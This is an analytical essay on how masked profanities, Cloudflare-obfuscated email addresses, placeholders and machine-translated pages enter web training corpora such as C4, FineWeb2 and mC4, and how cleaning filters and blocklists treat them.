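The procedure cannot work on "#!$%@?", which shows no letters and has six characters whatever the length of the original word. If Wykop's list had 300 words, all 300 would produce this string, and the best guess from the string alone would be the most commonly used of them. The rest of the sentence might narrow the choice, but the result would still be a guess. The masking also removes the word's ending, which in Polish shows gender, number and case. An unmasking script should skip this string, because comparing lengths would wrongly favour six-letter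 profanities.

Okulska and colleagues do not report how often their procedure restores the right word. They trained four classifiers to separate harmful posts from neutral ones, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines precision with the share of harmful posts found). But they trained the classifiers without unmasking anything, so this result does not measure how well the unmasking script works. The script would be simple to test because the dataset also contains profanities in full. Somebody could mask a few hundred of them in the users' various styles, run the script and count the correct answers.

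### How researchers mask the words they quote

Scientific papers also enter training corpora, and researchers who study abusive language often mask words in their examples. Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing Scientific Publications*, surveyed 150 papers from three computational linguistics conferences and a workshop on online abuse, all held in 2021. They found the papers mainly by searching for "\*" and "#", so the survey shows how researchers mask words better than it shows how often.

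Researchers who masked words all used asterisks, but they hid different letters. They most often hid vowels, while some hid two letters, only the first, or everything except the first. One paper quoted the phrase "All you n\* and s\*", which few readers could decipher. Some papers masked one word heavily and another lightly, and one masked the same word in two ways, so a reader might take it for two different words. Some writers also mistakenly inserted an asterisk without removing a letter, as if "crap" had become `cr*ap`, which would lead a program that counts characters to look for a five-letter word.

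The researchers usually masked English profanities but left those in other languages readable. They also disagreed about which words needed masking, and some hid words such as "dumb" that are offensive only in certain contexts. In a corpus built from these papers, masking would therefore vary by language and researcher rather than follow a site-level rule.

Nozza and Hovy propose a standard in which writers hide only the first vowel. Their tool, PROF, has a table of 203 profanities in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, each with its masked form and, where possible, a link to a definition. PROF uses the table to mask words and to restore them. Hiding one vowel in an English word leaves at most six possibilities, counting "y", while hiding any three letters leaves 17,576 (26 × 26 × 26). One hidden vowel can still be ambiguous, since `sh*t` also fits "shot" and "shut", but people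 don't normally mask those words.

The BAN-PL paper has similar inconsistencies. One version prints a vulgar Polish word in full in a sample post, and another replaces three of its letters with asterisks. A second word in the same post has four asterisks in one version and five in the other. The post itself did not change, so Okulska and colleagues must have added at least some of the asterisks. An auditor who finds a masked word inside a quotation should consider whether the person quoting it did the masking.

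### Cloudflare's hidden email addresses

"[email protected]" is a fixed string like Wykop's, but the original address usually survives in the page's code. *An Analysis of Cloudflare's Email Address Obfuscation* describes the encoding method, which was worked out from the script that restores addresses for human readers. Cloudflare combines each byte of the address with a one-byte key using XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Applying the same key again decodes the address.

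Take the invented address `ana@example.org` and the key 2a. These values are hexadecimal, a notation in which two digits represent one byte. The letter "a" has the code 61, which is 01100001 in binary, and the key is 00101010. XOR gives 01001011, or 4b. The whole address works out as follows:

```
character   a  n  a  @  e  x  a  m  p  l  e  .  o  r  g
code        61 6e 61 40 65 78 61 6d 70 6c 65 2e 6f 72 67
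XOR 2a      4b 44 4b 6a 4f 52 4b 47 5a 46 4f 04 45 58 4d
```

Cloudflare puts the key in front of the encoded bytes and places the result in a link. In simplified form, the page then contains:

```
<a href="/cdn-cgi/l/email-protection#2a4b444b6a4f524b475a464f0445584d">[email protected]</a>
```

To decode the address, the script reads the first byte, 2a, as the key. It then combines the key with each remaining byte, so 4b gives 61, which is "a", and 44 gives 6e, which is "n". After 15 bytes it has `ana@example.org` again. Letters outside the basic English set can take up to four bytes each, so a decoder has to recover all the bytes before turning them into characters.

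*An Analysis of Cloudflare's Email Address Obfuscation* quotes a Cloudflare security engineer who considers the weak encoding acceptable because the feature is meant only to stop simple address-collecting programs. Corpus builders who decoded the addresses before extraction would have to decide whether they want personal addresses in the corpus.

Once extraction drops the link, only the placeholder is left, and nobody can decode it. If a department's page lists ten people, the corpus will have ten identical placeholders next to ten different names.

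Sometimes another page has the hidden email address in plain text, but this happens too rarely to provide a general repair method. Huang and colleagues looked at the 8,186 scholars whose main address was hidden, by Cloudflare or otherwise, and found a plain copy of the same address for 509 of them, or 6.2%.

If a link's visible text is "contact" and the address appears only in the link's code, the extracted text is "contact" both before and after Cloudflare's change, because extraction drops the address anyway. Counting encoded links in the HTML therefore overstates how often Cloudflare altered the visible text.

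In Huang and colleagues' study, Cloudflare's protection covered 547 scholars at 112 institutions, about 3% of the scholars with an address. A larger group, 5.5%, had addresses that appeared only after a browser ran the page's scripts, so a crawler that saves only the page source would miss those too. Both figures come from academic homepages, and the rates for shops or forums could be quite different.

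A host that uses the feature may still have some plain addresses, because Cloudflare lets site owners exempt an address by placing HTML comments around it, or switch the feature off for part of a site. Plain addresses on some pages are therefore only weak evidence that the host's other pages are unaltered.

### When code looks like an email address

Cloudflare leaves some parts of a page alone, such as scripts and the text boxes in forms, because changing them might break the site. Its list of exceptions does not include `pre` and `code`, the HTML elements that web authors normally use to display program code.

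This probably explains a complaint from Rosetta Code, a site of solutions to the same tasks in many programming languages. In *Email protection in code*, Tommy (2019) reported that "email protected" sometimes replaced source code in Forth, where "@" means "fetch a stored value". He listed the standard commands `R@`, `2R@`, `C@`, `2@`, `F@`, `SF@` and `DF@`. Another user, Gerard Schildberger, had seen the same damage in pictures made of typed characters, even inside `pre` tags. He thought he remembered that Cloudflare was responsible but was not sure.

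A short Forth definition shows how much one replacement can matter:

```
: COUNT  DUP 1+ SWAP C@ ;
: COUNT  DUP 1+ SWAP [email protected] ;
```

The first line defines a command, COUNT, that takes the location of a stored text whose first byte gives its length. It returns the location of the text itself and the length, which `C@` fetches. The second line no longer works because Forth has no command called "[email". `2@` or `F@` would also be grammatical there, so a programmer has to know what COUNT should do to repair the line.

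A cleaning rule that deleted the placeholder would make things worse. It would leave `: COUNT DUP 1+ SWAP ;`, which is valid Forth but returns the wrong number, with no visible sign of damage.

One difficulty with blaming Cloudflare is that its documentation describes a feature for email addresses only, and `C@` does not look much like one because it has nothing after the "@". Cloudflare's matching rule may have been looser than the documentation suggests, or the characters around the command may have triggered it. Tommy also pointed out that Forth programmers can give commands names like `something@somethingelse`, which almost any rule would mistake for email addresses. If Cloudflare did make the changes, the original code was probably still in the HTML in encoded form, and the usual decoding would recover it.

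Contributors could avoid the problem by typing the HTML code for "@", which most browsers would show as "@". Where they did so, a later crawl of the same page may contain intact code. Tommy disliked having to mangle the source this way.

Tutorials on running servers are a better place to look for this damage than Forth examples. Few websites display Forth, but many display commands for logging in to another computer, such as `ssh ana@example.org`, which contains text in the form of an email address. A useful first search is for "[email protected]" directly after a command such as `ssh` or `scp`.

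### Placeholders the corpus builders added

Many corpus builders remove email addresses themselves. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. Of the 2,034,894 documents sampled, 3.74% (about 76,000) contained the builders' own placeholders, while only 0.009% (about 180) still had a real email address.

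In one run of the audit, an AI model explored the corpus and recorded "documents whose email addresses were silently replaced by placeholders" as a possible defect. It counted 76,133 of them, which is almost exactly 3.74% of the sample, so the count evidently covers only the sample and not all 26.5 million Slovak documents. If the rate holds throughout, the full corpus has about 990,000. No human checked this finding, although searching for a fixed string leaves less room for error than detecting most of the other defects in the audit.

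Šuppa and colleagues conclude that FineWeb2's anonymisation is close to complete, which is convincing for email addresses in the usual form. But a search for that form would miss "jana [at] example [dot] org", and nearly a quarter of the scholars in Huang and colleagues' study used substitutes of that kind. Such substitutes may be less common on Slovak web pages in general, but the share of documents with an address a person could read is probably higher than 0.009%.

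The 3.74% also doesn't measure how often websites rewrote text, because the builders' program could not find an address that Cloudflare had already hidden. Measuring how often websites hid addresses requires a separate search for the strings they used. If a website used the same placeholder as the builders, an auditor could not tell the two apart in the extracted text and would have to go back to the crawl.

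Some placeholders keep more information than others. BAN-PL replaces personal details with the tags {USERNAME}, {URL}, [surname], [pseudonym], [address], [email], [phonenumber] and [number]. A reader of "[surname] is lying" can tell that the post was about a named person, which "#!$%@?" would not reveal. But [surname] also replaces adjectives formed from names and names that users had distorted, so any insult in the distortion is lost.

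English tags in Polish posts are easy to recognise as the corpus builders' work. In an English corpus, "Dear [surname]" might instead come from a page of sample letters whose author typed the brackets. The surrounding text will usually show which it is, because a sample letter tends to have several such gaps. The corpus documentation should also list the tags the builders used.

Auditors can add placeholders too. Šuppa and colleagues replaced any surviving real address with a marker before giving the text to their AI model, and their published logs contain the redacted version. A placeholder count from those logs would include the auditors' own markers, so counts should come from the corpus itself.

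## Recognising machine-translated copies of sites

The best evidence that a page was machine-translated is usually outside the text, in the page's address or in copies of the same page in other languages. Machine translation leaves no black squares or fixed string to search for, and a good translation reads like ordinary writing.

Platforms such as Discourse and Reddit machine-translate their users' posts, and Google's patent database does the same with records from foreign patent offices. Other publishers write one set of pages and machine-translate it into dozens of languages, apparently to earn money from advertising.

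### Reddit's translated threads

A translated Reddit thread has the same address as the original plus a language code, such as `?tl=fr` for French, and links back to the original, according to GSQi's *Reddit AI translations have scaled across languages and Google rankings are booming* (2025), a post on a search consultant's blog. Discourse forums use the same ending in their addresses.

Reddit has quickly increased the number of languages it translates into. In its *Q4 24 Earnings Call Transcript*, from February 2025, chief executive Steve Huffman told investors that translation was "rolling out in eight languages". The number was 30 in Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and 35 in its *Q4 2025 Letter to shareholders*. In April 2025, GSQi found up to 22 languages in the hreflang tags of some threads, which fits the company's figures, although the tags may count regional versions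 of one language separately.

Nobody outside the two companies seems to know how many translated threads Google has indexed. GSQi estimated "millions" from search rankings. Peec, a company that tracks which pages AI search tools cite, analysed 64.77 million citations of Reddit in 20 countries between 1 March and 10 June 2026 and found that 3.7 million (5.71%) led to translated threads. The share was below 1% in English-speaking countries and between 24% and 42% elsewhere. It also varied by search tool, and ChatGPT's share fell from 6.14% in April to 0.30% in early June. These figures don't show how many translated threads exist, because one thread can collect tens of thousands of citations.

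Google has indexed millions of Reddit's translated pages, but recent Common Crawl crawls should contain few Reddit threads in any language, unless Reddit has made an exception for Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. Reddit gives search engines a version of this file that explicitly allows the translated pages, but GSQi found that other visitors get a version that forbids all crawling. Translated threads could still enter a corpus through other crawlers, or when people copy them to other sites.

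Google used to discourage sites from publishing automatic translations. Its guide for multilingual sites recommended using robots.txt to keep them out of search, and GSQi knew of sites that Google had penalised for publishing them in bulk. In June 2025 the company softened its position. Schwartz's *Reddit uses AI to translate millions of pages* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google's policies "do not strictly define content that has been translated by AI as spam". Google also removed the advice about robots.txt. Its spam policy still forbids sites from using automated methods, including translation, to produce large amounts of unoriginal text with little value to readers.

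Reddit's executives had told investors that Google "totally sanctioned" the practice, but the spokesperson declined to discuss particular sites, so the statement is not an endorsement of Reddit. The deleted advice may matter more to corpus builders than the statement, because a site that followed it by blocking every crawler also kept its translations out of Common Crawl, and new sites have less reason to block crawlers.

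### Whose opinion is it?

Translation can make an opinion seem to come from somewhere else. GSQi's examples include a Filipino copy of a thread from a forum about exams in Singapore. In a Filipino corpus, complaints about Singapore's schools might look like the views of students in the Philippines. Another example is a thread about catching mice. The address of its translated copy ends in `?tl=es-es`, the code for Spanish as used in Spain. The code describes the intended readers, but the people giving the advice may never have been to Spain and may recommend traps that Spanish shops don't sell.

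Names cause a different problem. In a third thread, which Reddit offers in Hindi, a user asks what the name "Johan" means. A translator can leave the name in Latin letters or respell it in Devanagari script. If it respells the name, any advice in the thread about choosing between "Johan" and "Johann" may stop making sense.

Machine translation may render jokes and idioms literally or replace them with local equivalents that the writer never used. The replacements are harder to notice because they sound more natural. Reddit calls itself "the most human place on the internet" in its letter to shareholders, and many corpus builders want its text because people wrote it. In a translated thread, a model has chosen all the words used to express people's ideas.

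### Patents in C4

A database can translate records written by people who never dealt with it. Google's patent site, patents.google.com, is the largest single source of text in C4 by tokens. Google machine-translates patents into English if they exist only in another language. C4's builders wanted natural English, but their language check would not remove these translations because they are in English.

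*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gives the number of patents in C4 from each patent office. The total is 90,671, of which 70,489 come from the United States. Another 9,588, or 10.6%, come from offices that require some other language:

| Patent office | Patents in C4 | Required language |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4,554 | Japanese |
| China | 2,283 | Chinese |
| South Korea | 1,554 | Korean |
| Germany | 338 | German |
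| Taiwan | 332 | Chinese |
| France | 271 | French |
| Mexico | 138 | Spanish |
| Sweden | 118 | Swedish |

The 10.6% is an upper bound on machine translations from these eight offices, because many offices also let applicants submit their own translations. The share for the whole site could be higher, because the figure leaves out 6,737 patents from the European Patent Office, which accepts English, French and German, and the World Intellectual Property Organization, which accepts various languages. It also leaves out 711 patents from small offices. If all of these were translations too, the share would be 18.8%.

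These percentages are for one site. The 90,671 patents make up about one in 4,000 of C4's documents, but a larger share of its text because patents are long. C4 probably contains enough translated patents for a model to learn their phrasing for technical subjects, but an auditor can infer little from them about how much of C4 as a whole is machine-translated.

A patent's web address shows the patent office, but not always the original language. In `patents.google.com/patent/CN1199926A/en`, "CN" stands for China and "en" for the English version. Another patent in C4, WO1998039809A1, was originally in German, but "WO" stands for the World Intellectual Property Organization and doesn't indicate a language. A Japanese patent may have been written first in English, since an American company that files in Japan needs a Japanese text. If Google then translated that text into English, the English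 in C4 would be a translation of a translation.

For some old patents, software first read the words from scanned paper, and a translation system then translated the result. Such software misspells some words and skips others. The misspellings are visible in an untranslated document, but a translation system may turn a misread word into a wrong word that is spelled correctly.

### Sentences that exist in many languages

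*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) is the foundational study measuring translated text across the web. The researchers looked for sentences that exist in many languages, rather than checking web addresses or testing individual pages, reasoning that few publishers would pay people to translate a page into eight languages.

They started with ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots. Its builders used LASER, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which are similar for sentences with the same meaning in any language. The builders then paired the sentences whose numbers matched most closely.

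Thompson and colleagues joined pairs that shared a sentence. For example, if one pair links "hello" to the Spanish "hola" and another links "hello" to the Portuguese "olá", the three words form one set. After removing duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion sets, covering 90 languages.

| Languages in the set | Share of all sentences in sets | Average length in English (characters) | Average quality score |
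|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 103.7 | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 86.0 | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 59.9 | 68.3 |

The last three rows add up to 57.1%. This is the share of sentences in sets of at least three languages, among sentences that have at least one translation. It is not the share of the web that machines translated. Thompson and colleagues found at least one translation for only 9.4% of the English sentences in the crawls and 17.5% of the French ones.

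Those two figures include originals as well as translations. If each set has one original, about 4.2 billion of the 6.4 billion sentences are translations made by people or machines.

The evidence for machine translation is in the last column of the table. A program called CometQE estimated how people would rate each translation, using a million sentence pairs for each of eight language pairs, such as English to German. In all eight, estimated quality fell as the number of languages a text appeared in rose. One would expect this if publishers used cheap software to translate texts into many languages at once, whereas human translators should not do worse work because a text also exists in other languages.

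The results count against two other explanations for the decline. Sentences in large sets are shorter, which might affect the scores, but the decline remained when the researchers compared sentences of similar length. The decline was also no smaller for pairs that include English, as it should have been if French and German sentences in a large set matched badly because both come from an English original. English to German fell by 6.8 points, against 5.8 for French to German.

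The way ccMatrix was built is a more serious difficulty. LASER scores machine translations about 2.8 points higher than human ones on a 100-point scale, so ccMatrix probably contains too few human translations. Common Crawl may also contain too much translated text, because it finds new pages by following links and multilingual sites often link their language versions together. But LASER misses many matches in small languages, which would lower the counts for those languages.

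The evidence of machine translation is strongest for small languages. In the ten languages with the most text, the average sentence belonged to a set of translations in 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. The developers of ParaCrawl, another multilingual corpus, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules to filter out common translation plug-ins removed most of their matched text in small languages. This is useful support because the rules rely on the pages' code or addresses, not on quality scores.

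Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large part of the web's text in small languages is machine-translated. This is plausible, but they could calculate the translated share for only the 54 largest of their 90 languages. For the other 36, they knew how many sentences had translations but not how many sentences the crawls contained. The conclusion also doesn't apply to languages that no translation system supports.

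The researchers also asked linguists to sort 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of sentences in sets of two languages and 40.1% in sets of eight or more. When the researchers searched the web for 100 of the opinion sentences from the large sets, they found that most came from undemanding articles, such as one on deciding to be happy and one giving six tips to new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation, so these articles were probably written in English and then translated. Someone reading them in a smaller language could easily mistake the advice for local opinion.

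The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before language models were commonly used for translation. Better systems should narrow the quality gap, so the same test would probably give weaker evidence today, even if the web now has far more machine translation. Matching sentences across languages should still work, because a good translation is at least as easy to match as a bad one. But a match alone doesn't show whether a person or a machine translated the sentence.

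### Yiddish pages in mC4

In *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) built a language model for Yiddish, which has about a million speakers. Before choosing their training text, they audited the Yiddish part of mC4, the multilingual version of C4. They classified all 143,708 pages, from 7,621 domains, so their percentages have no sampling error, though some pages may be misclassified.

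They found that 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources, such as newspapers and forums, and 29.8% were probably machine-translated. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which shares an alphabet with Yiddish. The remaining 6.2% were short fragments, multilingual pages and small sites that nobody had catalogued.

The 29.8% figure is based mainly on web addresses. Katz and colleagues looked for a language code at the start of the domain (`yi.itsmygame.org`, `yid.feminineclub.com`), in the path (`/yi/`) or after a question mark. An auditor has to allow for several codes per language, since the Slovak copies were at addresses starting with "slo." instead of the usual "sk".

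A language code in a site's address is, on its own, weak evidence that the site is machine-translated. Native speakers write the Yiddish edition of the newspaper *Forward*, for example, which is at `yiddish.forward.com`. The researchers also counted how many language editions each site had, using an index of Common Crawl from the same period as mC4. In samples of 50 domains, the suspected sites had an average of 25 other editions, while the native ones had fewer than one. Other auditors could easily copy this test, since it needs only a list of addresses and no knowledge of the language.

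This method can wrongly flag institutions that do publish in many languages, such as government sites with genuine Yiddish pages. In a manual check of several hundred domains, nearly all the suspected ones offered gambling, games, pornography or mass-produced articles. Most native speakers of Yiddish today belong to strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, which are very unlikely to publish such pages. A gambling site in Spanish or Polish would be much weaker evidence of machine translation.

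Katz and colleagues also checked the vocabulary. Yiddish is a Germanic language with many words from Hebrew and Aramaic. A character in one story from their collection mentions the "beys-medresh", which the English translator renders as "prayer house". A system translating "prayer house" back into Yiddish might well choose a Germanic compound. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin averaged 10.2% of the content words on pages from known sources and 3.6% on the suspected pages.

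Some of that difference may come from subject matter. Many of those words concern religion and community life, so a gambling page would probably contain fewer of them even if a native speaker wrote it. The address and the number of editions are therefore better evidence than the vocabulary, which mainly shows that the two groups of pages differ.

The researchers describe the 29.8% as a lower bound because the leftover pages may include other translations, such as machine translations at addresses without a language code. The figure could be too high if the address rule caught enough genuine pages, but the manual checks make a large overestimate unlikely. It is a share of pages, and the share of words could be quite different.

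The main address clues, and the ways they can mislead, are as follows.

| Address | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| `?tl=fr` (Reddit, Discourse) | A French copy of a thread | Whether the posts are in French, since some of Discourse's copies still have the original text |
| `/patent/CN…/en` (Google's patent site) | An English version of a Chinese patent | Whether the applicant supplied the English |
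| `yi.`, `yid.` or `/yi/` | A Yiddish edition of a larger site | How many other languages the site has |
| No language code | Nothing either way | Whether the same page exists elsewhere in another language |

### Detecting translation from the text alone

An auditor may have no addresses, or only addresses without codes. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether software could distinguish machine translations from human ones without seeing the original. It used English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans text from European Union law, health courses, conversations and a standard translation test.

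The researchers first tested three general language models from 2025 as detectors: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a passage and asked whether a human or a machine had translated it. The answer was usually "human". On English text, the models correctly identified 68–90% of the human translations but only 14–30% of the machine translations. They did better on Spanish, identifying 56–60% of machine translations, but this fell to 25–41% when the prompt included six labelled examples.

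The better a translation was, the less often these models flagged it. With examples in the prompt, they flagged about 46% of the lowest-quality machine translations and 16% of the best. An auditor who asked a chatbot to check a corpus would therefore mostly find bad translations, and might conclude that good ones were rare. Newer models may be better, but an auditor should test them on known machine translations first.

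Yemanberhan and colleagues also trained two smaller models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, to recognise machine translation. For English and Spanish, the training data was 110,000 sentences of EU law, with machine translations by four freely available systems. On single sentences from English health courses, the two detectors did hardly better than guessing, and XLM-R wrongly flagged two thirds of the human translations.

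Longer passages could help a lot, but didn't always. The researchers joined neighbouring sentences into passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on human and machine translations, which would be 50% for guessing. XLM-R's balanced accuracy rose from 51% to 86% on the English health courses but fell from 71% to 66% on English law.

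The researchers then tested the detectors on translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which had supplied training data. The table gives the results for passages, with "familiar" meaning the four systems used in training and "new" meaning these three.

| Text | Detector | Familiar systems caught | New systems caught | Human translations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
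| English law | mDeBERTa | 94% | 85% | 29% |
| English law | XLM-R | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| English health | mDeBERTa | 84% | 75% | 33% |
| English health | XLM-R | 99% | 93% | 25% |
| English conversation | mDeBERTa | 74% | 65% | 19% |
| English conversation | XLM-R | 99% | 92% | 36% |
| Spanish law | mDeBERTa | 76% | 66% | 34% |
| Spanish law | XLM-R | 81% | 71% | 23% |
| Spanish health | mDeBERTa | 87% | 76% | 26% |
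| Spanish health | XLM-R | 94% | 82% | 29% |

In every row, both detectors' detection rates were 6 to 12 percentage points lower for translations by new systems. Translated web text will often come from a new system. Reddit, for example, says it built and trained its translation models internally, so outsiders cannot easily use them to produce training examples for a detector.

False alarms are a bigger problem for anyone filtering a corpus. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages, of which 100 are machine translations, and XLM-R performs as it did on the English health courses. It would catch about 97 of the 100 but flag about 221 of the 900 human passages, so only 30% of the flagged passages would be machine translations. If the corpus had ten machine translations instead of 100, the figure would be about 4%.

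That calculation assumes that the detector flags original writing as often as it flags human translation. Yemanberhan and colleagues compared human translations only with machine translations, but most human text on the web is original. The detector might raise more or fewer false alarms on original writing, so an auditor would have to measure the rate on the corpus in question. Some of the "human" translations may also be machine output that a person corrected, which would make the detectors look worse than they are.

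The highest score in the study was 97% balanced accuracy, for mDeBERTa on Afrikaans. That score shouldn't be expected in practice, because the researchers trained and tested the Afrikaans detectors on the same dataset and used only familiar systems in the test. Under the same conditions, mDeBERTa scored 73% on Swahili and XLM-R scored 75%.

These detectors should be more useful for judging whole sites than single passages. If XLM-R flags a quarter of human passages and nearly all machine translations, it should flag about 12 of 50 passages from an ordinary site and about 48 of 50 from a translated one, a difference that even a mediocre detector could reveal. A site's subject or style might raise the false-alarm rate on all its pages, so the auditor should compare the suspect site with one known to be human-written, in the same language and on the same subject, and then look for the originals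 of a few flagged pages.

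## What standard cleaning removes and what it lets through

Cleaning pipelines remove pages that are obscene, repetitive, badly formed or in the wrong language. A forum post in which a filter changed "cat" to "dog" usually has none of these faults, so it should pass every step. The table gives the likely outcome for a 300-word post with one replaced word, one mask or one placeholder, and for a fluent translation of the whole post. The entries follow from the published rules of C4 and FineWeb, not from a test on rewritten pages.

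| Step | Replaced word | Mask | Placeholder | Fluent translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Passes | Passes | Passes, without the encoded address | Passes, without its language tags |
| Language identification | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the builder wants that language |
| Line and length rules | Passes | Passes unless masks fill the page | Usually passes | Passes |
| Word blocklist | Passes unless the new word is listed | Usually passes | Passes | Passes unless it contains a listed word |
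| Deduplication | A matter of chance if an unaltered copy exists | The same | The same | Passes |
| Learned quality score | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | May be high |

### Extraction and user comments

An extraction program may mistake users' comments for boilerplate and drop them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often this happens. They replaced the real comments in stored copies of crawled pages with simulated ones, then ran the extraction program used to build two open corpora, Dolma 3 and DCLM. The extracted text still contained 71.9% of the simulated comments.

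Only 5.5% of the pages then passed the later steps. 28.8% met the rules on length, repetition and symbols, 40.4% of those passed the English check, and 47.1% of the remainder had a high enough quality score. For pages with their original comments, the overall figure was 7.2%. Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. If real comments survive extraction as often as simulated ones, about one crawled page in 570 would add its comments to the corpus (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072).

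The experiment did not test word filters, so it is only an analogy. But a changed word should not cause an extraction program to drop a comment, so comments altered by a filter should survive about as often as others. Forum posts may survive more often than comments because they are the main text of the page.

### Language, line and length rules

C4's builders kept a page only if a language classifier gave it at least a 99% probability of being English. Replacing "cat" with "dog" or with a row of asterisks wouldn't lower that probability much. A good translation into English would also pass, as the translated Japanese and Chinese patents in C4 did.

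Builders of corpora in other languages often have to accept pages whose language is less certain. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sets each language's minimum score one standard deviation below the median, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. For Swahili, a minimum of around 0.3 produced the best models, and even that removed almost 65% of the text. A machine translation in standard Swahili may well score higher than a Swahili speaker's post full of slang and English words. If so, a stricter minimum would raise the share of translations in the remaining text.

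C4's line rules depended mostly on layout. They kept only lines that ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. "Write to [email protected]." would stay. "Email: [email protected]" would be removed, as would the same line with the original address, "Email: ana@example.org". To exclude program code, C4's builders also dropped any page with an opening curly bracket in its remaining lines. A page could therefore be dropped for containing a tag such as {USERNAME}, but not for containing [surname].

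A repeated placeholder can also get a page removed. Penedo and colleagues dropped pages from FineWeb if at least 10% of their characters were in duplicated lines. Suppose a staff page has ten biographies of 120 characters, each followed by a different email address on its own line. No lines are duplicated until Cloudflare replaces the addresses with its 17-character placeholder, which makes ten lines identical. Even if the first copy isn't counted, the duplicates make up 153 of the page's 1,370 characters, or 11%, so the filter would remove the page.

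### C4's word list

C4's builders also dropped pages that contained a word from a list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gives the size of the corpus with and without this filter, so the amount it removed is easy to calculate.

| | Without the list | With the list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 395 million | 365 million | 30 million (7.6%) |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 42 billion (21.2%) |
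| Tokens per document | 501 | 427 | 1,400 |

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* gives an exact count of 393.8 million documents when the list isn't applied, so the list removes 7.3% of them. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, and on either count the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed.

The list has over 400 words, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. The image library Shutterstock made it to keep words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* calls the choice of words subjective and gives the test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Leaving a word out of search suggestions does little harm, since a customer can still type it. A corpus filter that uses the same list removes a whole page each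 time it finds a listed word.

Nobody maintains the original list any more. A successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, combines many other lists and has over 50,000 words in 75 languages. Applying it in the same way would presumably remove far more text.

Much of the text that C4's blocklist removed was harmless. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The grouping is rough, and a medical group may contain some pornography, but the list clearly removed a lot of other text too.

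### Why the plain word goes and the masked one stays

An early version of C4's cleaning code, 2.3.0, is in the edit history of Hugging Face's dataset card. It looks for a listed word with a character other than a letter on each side:

```
[^a-z](word1|word2|...)[^a-z]
```

This avoids the Scunthorpe problem, since "Essex" has letters in front of "sex". But hyphens and asterisks count as boundaries, which produces some odd results:

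| Text in the middle of a line | Page | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Essex" | stays | Letters come before "sex" |
| "same-sex marriage" | goes | The hyphen and the space isolate "sex" |
| "s\*x" | stays | The asterisk breaks up the word |
| "ass\*\*\*\*" | goes | The visible letters are a listed word |
| "Dick Tracy" | goes | The first name is a listed word |
| "\*\*bleep\*\* Tracy" | stays | The forum's filter has removed the name |

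The code matches a listed word only if a character comes before it, so it misses "Sex" at the start of a line. It also checks only lines that have passed the earlier rules, so a listed word in a heading without a full stop doesn't trigger the filter. Later versions may differ on these details.

The JavaScript rule has the same weakness. C4's builders deleted every line containing "javascript", mainly to remove notices asking visitors to enable JavaScript. Yahoo Mail's altered spelling, "java-script", would have passed this filter.

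The effect on forums could be large. Suppose members of two forums write in the same way, with a listed word in one post out of every 100, but one forum shows the words and the other masks them completely. On the forum that shows them, a page with a single post has a 1% chance of removal, while a page with 100 posts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The corpus would then contain little more than a third of that forum's 100-post pages and all of the masking forum's pages.

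A blocklist can therefore raise the share of rewritten text in a corpus. Pages from a forum that replaces swear words with ordinary words pass the blocklist as easily as pages from one that masks them, but they contain no asterisks for an auditor to find. The size of the effect in C4 is unknown, because *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined the pages that the list removed, not the masked pages that stayed. An auditor could measure part of the effect by comparing the number of masks per thousand forum pages in the two published versions of the corpus.

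### Whose text the lists remove

The list removed documents in some dialects far more often than in others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* also estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model may mistake sexual slang for a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap, but probably not by enough to explain a sevenfold difference. After filtering with the list, only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English.

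Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small manual check of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The rest were the kind of page the builders wanted to drop.

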